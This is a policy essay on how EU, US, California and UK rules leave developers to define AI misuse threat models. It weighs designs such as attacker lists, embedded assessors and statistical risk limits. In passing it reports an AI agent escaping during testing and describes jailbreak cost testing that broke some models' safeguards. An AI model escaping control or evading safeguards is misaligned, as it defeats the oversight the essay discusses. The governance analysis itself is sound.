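Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but can intervene if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises both positions.

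This dispute matters less for misuse, because the hospital gang would normally use a model that is already on sale. But developers make many of their decisions about threats while a model is still in development, and if Scannell is right, the AI Office may have little say until the developer is ready to release it.

The incidents also showed how much the AI Office relies on developers for information. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, writes that OpenAI did disclose the attack to the AI Office and that the Act's reporting duty covered it. But the duty may not cover future incidents.

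### Whose definitions does the AI Office enforce?

Martino Lena argued in November that access to documents and models isn't enough. The AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because providers still partly decide what counts as safe, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. These choices involve values as well as technique, and the AI Office can't challenge a choice that a company presents as a technical detail.

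One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task, so it was unclear whether the model could have done it. OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, assuming that the model was capable but unwilling.

Suppose a model is given 100 tasks, completes 40, refuses 30 and fails the other 30. It scores 70% if the company counts refusals as successes, 40% if it counts them as failures, and 57% (40 out of 70) if it leaves them out. If the threshold is 50%, the model crosses it under the first and third methods but not the second. OpenAI's choice is the right one for misuse, since an attacker who gets past the refusals can use the abilities behind them. A company that preferred a lower score could count differently and still call its method state of the art.

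Martino Lena is right that this makes companies hard to compare, but goes too far in calling the AI Office "blind" to such choices. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of key decisions and justify their methods, and Article 91 lets the AI Office demand this information. An official who knows that refusals are ambiguous can ask how the company counted them. Knowing what to ask is harder, especially when each company describes its choices in its own terms.

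The Commission and the EU Court of Justice, not providers, have the final word on what "appropriate" means. Signatories also recognise that they should interpret the Code in line with any AI Office guidance. The AI Office could therefore override a company's narrow reading of "appropriate" scenarios by publishing a different one, without amending the Code, but it hasn't yet done so.

A related complaint, made in an open letter to EU leaders by three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, is that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, for instance about evaluation results. Uuk reports that the groups want the EU to be able to verify these declarations. Article 92 already gives the Commission the legal power to do so, so the remaining question is who would do the work.

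### A few dozen people

The unit responsible had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In late September, the New York Times reported that the AI safety unit had about 40 staff, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in that unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They also warned that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow the latest developments in AI, because staff were always meeting urgent deadlines. Eight think tanks have since asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

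Forty people seem less inadequate given how few companies they would have to check. If 5 to 15 providers have to follow the systemic risk rules, as the drafters assumed, there would be about three to eight people per provider. That is enough to read every Model Report carefully and ask difficult questions, but probably not enough to repeat a two-week trial with novices for every important model, let alone recruit people with the skills of a trained group. The AI Office can bring in outside experts, and in November the Scientific Panel discussed what work to do first on cyber risk and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

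AI Founders expects enforcement to be selective and to start mostly from complaints. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. This approach might work better for threat models than it sounds. Outsiders can't easily tell when a developer has left out a type of attacker, but an employee may remember the meeting at which colleagues took trained groups off the list.

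The criticism about staffing is the more serious of the two. The AI Office could fix much of the problem with definitions by publishing a few pages of guidance, whereas a shortage of skilled testers weakens its evaluations and any corrective measures that depend on them. But even a small unit could easily ask every signatory which attackers it considered and which it left out, and the Commission has had the power to demand an answer since August.

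### Federal testers without a veto

No American agency enforces NIST's draft guide, but the federal government can still learn what a model is capable of because developers have agreed to let it test their models. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024. The companies submit models to the NIST centre formerly known as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, where researchers examine the consequences for national security.

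Such a test could show that a developer's threat model is too narrow. If government scientists found that a model helped a trained group complete the one step the group kept failing, the developer would learn that it had left out this kind of attacker. The developer would then decide how to respond. The focus on national security suggests that weapons and attacks on infrastructure will get more attention than scams that target pensioners.

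The department soon removed its announcement from the web. The Washington Post attributed this to sensitivities within the White House, according to Washington Technology.

By early June, President Trump had signed an executive order that added a second voluntary arrangement. It asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. National security agencies could get up to 30 days with the models most capable of cyberattacks, but the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

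The order called for a testing framework by 1 August. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished one, which covers models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It didn't release the document, the testing metrics or a start date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It also wouldn't say who had seen the document, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It still hadn't published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

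It makes sense to keep some of this secret, because a company that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and detailed attack scenarios might help attackers. Neither reason applies to a general description of which attackers the tests represent or what result would worry the government. Without such a description, outsiders can't tell whether the framework is more precise than NIST's draft or just as vague.

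The centre's independence is also in doubt. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had an informal reporting arrangement with officials at the centre, which is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. If testers answer to political staff, companies may wonder whether a warning, or the lack of one, reflects the evidence.

The FTC has more power than the testers, but uses it after something has gone wrong. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents. If the FTC brought a case, a court could examine how reasonable a company's precautions were, as in the Wyndham case. Nobody has tested whether that examination would extend to a threat model that left out an attacker.

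### California enforces promises

SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A framework must cover the company's thresholds, how it reduces catastrophic risk and how it uses outside assessors, among other topics. Companies must also notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

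Only the state's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under these rules, and can do so if a company omits a required document, fails to report an incident, makes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or doesn't comply with its own framework. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for the company's thresholds or threat scenarios.

A company that promised to test its model against trained groups and then skipped the tests would therefore break the law, while a company whose framework mentioned only novices could follow it fully and face no penalty, even though its threat model was worse. The law requires a framework to cover certain topics and the company to follow it, but sets almost no standard for the quality of what the company writes.

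This gives companies a reason to make few promises and to word them vaguely. In its dispute with the Midas Project, OpenAI could call its commitment ambiguous, and a company with no such commitment would have had nothing to defend. The ban on misleading statements limits this somewhat, because a company that considered only novices couldn't safely claim to have considered every serious attacker.

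The penalties are also small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and the law's main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a single violation costs less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum is 3% of revenue, which is about $15 million for a company with revenue of $500 million and $600 million for one with revenue of $20 billion. Penalties for several violations in California could add up, however. A company with revenue of $20 billion might worry more about a public lawsuit than about the penalty.

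### Testing by invitation in the UK

The AI Security Institute tests models before release, but it can't require developers to take part. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic didn't give the Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before that model's release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company. Lena accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith. Still, a developer that can refuse one evaluator and invite another has considerable influence over who checks its work.

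The institute's strength is its staff. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter cited it as a model for the Commission because it had recruited specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind through head-hunting, high pay and fast hiring. They also noted that it had no regulation to enforce. Its testers may be better placed than the AI Office's to notice that a developer has overlooked trained groups. A sensible developer would listen to them, but there would be no penalty for ignoring them.

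### First say, last say and sanction

"Last say" in this table means the power to decide whether a threat model is good enough or, in the second row on SB 53, whether the company kept its promises.

| Regime | First say | Last say | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with or without the Code | Developer | European Commission, subject to the EU Court of Justice | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of the model |
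| NIST's draft guide | Developer | Developer | None |
| US testing agreements and the August 2026 framework | Developer | Developer | None |
| FTC consumer protection law (untested on threat models) | Developer | A court, if the case gets that far | Binding order, with fines for breaking it |
| SB 53, quality of the framework | Developer | Developer, if it covers the required topics | None |
| SB 53, adherence to the framework | Developer | A court, if the Attorney General sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
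| UK AI Security Institute | Developer | Developer | None |

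## Could the guidance be more exact without going out of date?

Parts of the guidance could be more exact. Governments could name the kinds of attacker that every developer has to consider, and put a figure on "severe" harm, without revising either very often. Test methods, hacking tools and the baseline for marginal risk change within months, so exact wording about them would soon become misleading. Several current proposals leave these questions open but have someone other than the developer answer them.

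### Deciding now or deciding later

"Appropriate" is a standard rather than a rule. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explained the difference by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule such as a speed limit requires before anyone acts, while a judge or official works out afterwards what a standard such as "drive safely" required.

Rules cost more to write. Standards cost more each time somebody applies them, because companies pay for advice on what they probably mean and officials have to work out the answer afresh. A rule is therefore cheaper overall when

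number of decisions × (cost per decision under the standard − cost per decision under the rule) > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose agencies spend $3 million agreeing on a list of attackers. For each new AI model, the legal and expert work on whether the threat model covers enough then costs $50,000, instead of the $200,000 that the developer and the regulator would together spend arguing about what is "appropriate". The list saves $150,000 a model, so it pays for itself after 20 models. If ten companies each release three models a year, that takes eight months. The list would lose money if it went out of date in six months, but would repay its cost more than four times over if it lasted three years.

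These figures are invented, but they show why it matters how long a particular wording will last. The small number of leading developers is a reason to prefer a standard, but each one faces the same question with every release, which is a reason to prefer a rule.

Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to obey the law if they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. This is especially important for misuse because if a judge decides only after an attack that the developer should have considered trained groups, the ruling may help the next developer but is too late to protect the victims.

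His comparison also assumes that somebody eventually decides what the standard meant. NIST's draft doesn't require anyone to do that, so leaving its terms vague seems to save effort partly because no official examines the developer's answer.

### Rules about planning

Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) distinguishes three ways to regulate a company. To cut pollution, a government can make a factory install a particular filter, limit what comes out of the chimney, or make the factory study its own pollution and plan how to reduce it. Guidance on threat modelling takes the planning approach.

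Planning requirements suit industries where companies differ too much to all follow the same specific rules and officials can't easily measure the result. In food safety, for example, a cannery and a dairy have different hazards, so each works out where its food could become contaminated and how to prevent it. AI misuse fits these conditions quite well. Open and closed models need different safeguards, and because catastrophic attacks are rare, officials learn very little from a year without one.

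Coglianese and Lazer also saw the difficulties. A company can write a plan and ignore it. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, for example, required factories to plan reductions but not to follow the plans. It is also unclear what counts as good management, so officials have to get involved in a company's work at several stages.

AI developers have a weaker private incentive to plan well than a dairy does. Unsafe milk harms the dairy's own customers, but a gang could use a model to attack a hospital that has never bought anything from the developer.

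*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct argument for starting with open terms. It assumed that the risks of frontier AI were poorly understood, that many safety practices were still immature, and that developers were best placed to improve those practices. It therefore recommended that governments first require developers to follow broad principles, then probably move towards rules as knowledge improves.

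However, they paired those principles with close oversight and an urgent effort to build up regulators' expertise. The American and British guidance has no regulator to enforce its principles, and the EU's regulator is small. A government that has skipped the oversight can't cite their argument for open wording, because the oversight was meant to make that wording safe.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for a similar sequence, with "consensus safeguards" now and stronger rules as capabilities evolve. It makes sense not to wait for perfect rules. But if every leading company has to agree, the most reluctant one can keep the first safeguards weak, and nothing guarantees that the stronger rules will follow.

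### What is different about misuse

The usual argument for flexible guidance is that AI progresses quickly, so exact rules can go out of date. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations is a good example. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that developers were starting to get better results by having models reason for longer when they answer, which a count of training operations may miss. Caputo warned that overspecified rules can become a trap, but also thought rules need to be specific to mean anything.

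General wording can also go out of date. The Act regulates "models", and Caputo thought that word was becoming a problem as agents and larger systems became important sources of risk.

The kinds of people who might misuse a model change more slowly than training compute, which was only ever a proxy for danger. In January 2025, NIST described an organised group, a trained individual and a novice, and these are still sensible attackers to plan for. What they can do with a model has changed, and Anthropic's study of banned accounts suggests that skill at directing AI now matters more than technical skill in cyberattacks. A government list of attackers would have needed only an amendment to reflect that change.

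Developers are right to argue that they know their models best, as they can test a model months before outsiders see it. But a threat model also describes attackers, and security agencies know more about those. The company that knows a model best also gains the most from a lenient reading of the guidance, because deciding that a scenario needs another two-week trial would delay its own launch.

A developer might also cover every attacker on a published list and stop there, even if its own staff had thought of a worse one. Governments could reduce this danger by requiring developers to add scenarios of their own, but they would have to say how many, probably with a word like "appropriate". That vague term would then apply only to the additions, not to the whole threat model. Without a list, developers still decide for themselves when to stop looking for attackers.

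Whether a list would help attackers depends on how detailed it is. An entry such as "a trained group that wants to make a known pathogen" contains no instructions for making one. A description of where such groups usually fail, and how a model could get them past that step, might help attackers. An agency could publish the general entries and give the detailed descriptions to developers in confidence.

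### Who benefits from vagueness

Open terms tend to favour established companies. A large developer can ask its lawyers, and employees who used to work in government or sat in the drafting meetings, what "appropriate" is likely to mean. A newcomer has to guess, so it either spends too much or takes a legal risk it doesn't understand. Exact rules can favour large companies too, since they can afford the tests and often help write the rules, but a newcomer can at least read a free list of attackers.

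Vague wording also makes results hard to compare. FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four leading models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, but those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the testing. If each company had tested its own model in its own way, all four could have reported adequate safeguards, and readers would have struggled to tell which report to doubt.

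Small differences in method can change a test's result. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after minor changes in wording. An auditor who doesn't know the exact prompts a developer used could fail to reproduce an honestly reported result.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system grades them by how much capability an attacker gains, how broadly the technique works and how easy it is to use. It resembles CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate software flaws. A shared scale would let two companies compare their ratings of the same jailbreak,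 but each would still decide which attackers to plan for.

### Five designs

Each design below would settle a different open term, or move the decision about it to somebody else.

| Design | Open term | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum list of threat profiles | "Appropriate" scenarios, "adequate coverage" | A government agency; developers add to the list |
| Default methods | "State of the art" | An agency or standards body, unless the developer justifies a different method |
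| Numerical definitions with regular reviews | "Severe", "significant", "large-scale" | Legislators or an agency |
| Assessors inside companies | "Adequate" and "sufficient", case by case | The assessors, or the agency behind them |
| Statistical limits | Acceptable risk | A public authority sets the limit; testers measure against it |

### A minimum list of threat profiles

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned American plan, includes some of the mechanisms needed to make guidance more exact and keep it current. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents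 and publish them within six months.

The plan makes a good case for putting this step first. Without agreed levels, regulators can't set requirements, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts face more uncertainty about who is liable. The plan models the levels on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens.

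AI models are harder to classify than pathogens. A laboratory can look up the precautions for a known virus, and they will probably be the same next year. A language model may become more dangerous when somebody connects it to new tools or trains it further. The danger also depends on who is using it, since a model that barely helps a novice might still provide what a trained group lacks. The agencies therefore couldn't place a model on the scale without deciding which attackers to consider, and the plan doesn't name any. The plan also leaves out manipulation, which the EU Code includes.

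The missing list could be just nine profiles, pairing each of three kinds of misuse (weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation) with each of three kinds of attacker (a novice, a trained group and a state). A developer could drop a profile only by showing evidence that its model gives that attacker no meaningful help with that kind of misuse.

Suppose three of the nine need new trials at $500,000 each, and the developer can answer the other six from existing evidence for $20,000 each. The total for a new model is $1.62 million. That would be a minor expense for a leading developer but might be a significant one for a start-up, which is a reason to apply the list only to the most capable models.

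The agencies might fail to agree, especially since there are so many of them and they have only six months. A developer might also write nine superficial profiles. A list can require a company to consider the trained group, but the company may not do so carefully, so somebody still has to read the profiles.

### Defaults that a developer can depart from

An agency could recommend a particular test, such as a two-week trial with paid novices, and let a developer use a different one if the developer explains why it is at least as good. Signatories of the EU Code already have to justify their methods if the AI Office asks, but there is no official default to compare those methods with, so a justification can be hard to fault.

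This design handles technical change well because a developer can switch to a better test as soon as researchers find one, without waiting for anyone to amend the guidance. A developer that prefers a cheaper and weaker test has to argue for it in writing.

An agency could take its defaults from FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which consists entirely of defences that leading developers already use. The agency would not have to invent anything, and leading companies could not easily call the defaults impossible to meet. But the defaults would become stricter only as fast as industry practice did, so in the Code's terms they would be closer to best practice than to the state of the art. An agency that wanted stricter defaults would have to add methods from universities or government testers.

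The direct cost is low, since most developers would already be doing some of the work. The design would fail if companies sent in stock explanations and nobody challenged them. At three explanations for each of 30 models a year, an agency would have 90 to check. A few specialists could manage that, provided they had the authority to reject an explanation.

Martino Lena prefers to leave the choices to developers. She considers it overly optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards when the technology moves so fast. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life at which a developer has to make a value judgement, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Each developer would report what it decided at each point and on what principle, and the AI Office could then see which companies had made unusual decisions.

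That would be quick to start, since a first version could draw on documents that companies have already published. It would also suit decisions with no obviously correct answer, such as how to count a model's refusals during a test. But it would leave a bad choice in place until somebody objected to it. Including the question "Which attackers did you leave out, and why?" would expose the novice-only threat model. If developers only had to explain how they identified risks, the company could describe its brainstorm without mentioning the attackers it left out.

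### Numbers with a review date

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, shows how numbers can define when a rule applies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that it would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Developers already know similar figures from laws in California and New York.

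The figures would settle how bad a harm must be, but other terms in the draft are still vague. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court an "imminent" catastrophic risk. A careful threat model often describes an attack that might happen in the next few years. A developer could accept that such an attack would kill 500 people and still argue that it wasn't imminent. The bill would also override some state laws, and Anthropic conceded that the wording on that point was not precise enough.

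The numbers that are easiest to check before a model's release tend to be the ones that go out of date. A developer can measure training compute precisely in advance, but its connection with danger weakens as methods change. Nobody can count deaths before releasing a model, but figures for harm last well. Fifty deaths will be as bad in 2036 as they are now, and at 3% inflation a $1 billion threshold would lose only about a quarter of its real value in ten years.

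Regular reviews help keep exact guidance up to date, though the right interval depends on what is being reviewed. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU Code suggested reviewing its safety chapter perhaps every two years. That is frequent enough for a death-toll threshold, but not for a description of what attackers can do with current tools, because a review in July 2027 would come many months after the AI-driven attacks of autumn 2026. Legislators could also require an early review after specified events, such as a confirmed attack of a kind that the guidance doesn't mention.

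Reviewing the figures takes only a small staff, but new figures can disrupt a company that is halfway through developing a model, so it would need time to adjust. Reviews can also run late or attract lobbying. And any threshold encourages people to treat harm just below it as acceptable. If the threshold were 50 deaths, for example, a company might wrongly feel reassured by an estimate of 49.

### Assessors inside the company

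The most popular idea is to place outsiders where developers make decisions. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. GovAI published work on embedded assessments in September 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised to bring in embedded evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

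These arrangements differ in who chooses the assessor and what happens after a bad report. Under *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards during model development. They would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

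Congress has three bills on the subject. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who examines the models | How far government sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A model needs approval before release |
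| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

An embedded assessor can adapt to change better than any document. She can ask about a new kind of attack the day after it appears, and she might be at the meeting where somebody proposes taking trained groups off the list. The guidance could keep the word "adequate" because the developer would no longer be the only one applying it.

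An embedded examiner would still need a standard to apply. If examiners at two companies had no common list of attackers, one might accept a threat model that the other rejected, and both could defend their decisions. Embedded assessment would therefore work better alongside a minimum list than in place of one.

Staff would be the main expense. Ten examiners at each of five companies would be 50 people, more than the AI Office's entire safety unit. At $400,000 each for salary and support, they would cost $20 million a year. A government would find it harder to recruit 50 people who understand both frontier models and either biology or hacking than to pay them, especially since the companies they would examine want to hire the same people.

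An auditor hired by the developer can lose the contract by being difficult. A government examiner doesn't have that problem, but may come to share the company's view of what is reasonable after years in the same office. Governments could rotate examiners between companies, though the examiners would then lose some of the knowledge that made them useful. Hungary's proposal is also complicated by the fact that several of the leading laboratories are in the United States. European officials can demand documents from an American company that sells in Europe, but keeping a permanent team in its offices would probably require more cooperation from the company, and perhaps from the US government.

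Timing could be the most serious weakness. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but would have to rely on other sources to know when to use them until the evaluators arrived.

### Statistical limits

None of the designs so far settles how much risk is acceptable. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists "Define the harms and acceptable risks" first among ten gaps, ahead of access to models and the power to stop them.

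Levy and Perl propose a numerical limit on failure, as in aviation, where they say a safety-critical system such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. For AI, a public authority would set a maximum probability of failure, δ, and define the range of conditions in which the system must stay below it. A statistical test would then estimate the system's true failure rate without access to its inner workings.

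The test takes an input, makes many small random changes to it, and records how close the system comes to a wrong answer each time. It uses the pattern of those results to estimate how often a random change would cause an error. The estimates were within 1% of the exact answer on networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for researchers to calculate that answer. The method requires results that follow a bell curve or can be transformed to follow one, and Levy and Perl accept that this doesn't work in every field.

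A useful idea for AI guidance is to have an elected government or its agency make the value judgement about acceptable risk, and have engineers measure whether the system meets it. Under NIST's draft and the EU Code, the developer does both.

A simpler test shows how much testing a limit would require. Suppose an authority allows a model's safeguards to fail on at most one harmful request in a thousand, so δ = 0.001. If testers try *n* random harmful requests and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the model meets the limit once (1 − δ)^*n* falls to 0.05. That takes about 3,000 requests, which a developer could run automatically at little cost, whereas a trial with 3,000 human novices would not be feasible.

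Attackers don't choose their requests at random. Even if they did, a gang that sent 1,000 requests to a model exactly at the limit would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.999^1,000). A real gang would look for a phrasing that works and then use it every time. Levy and Perl say that their method measures a system's own errors and doesn't cover malicious attacks. A certificate of this kind could show the public that a car's automatic brakes are reliable, but a developer would be misusing it if it used one to show that its model was safe from the hospital gang.

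A limit for misuse would have to measure effort, and FAR.AI's test comes close to doing that. For example, an authority could require that breaking a model's safeguards cost a skilled attacker at least $100,000. It would have to decide who counts as skilled and hire testers good enough to find the cheapest attack, since a weak team would overestimate the cost of breaking any model. It would also need to repeat the test as attackers' tools improved. A model that passed in January might fail in June, but the authority could leave the limit unchanged.
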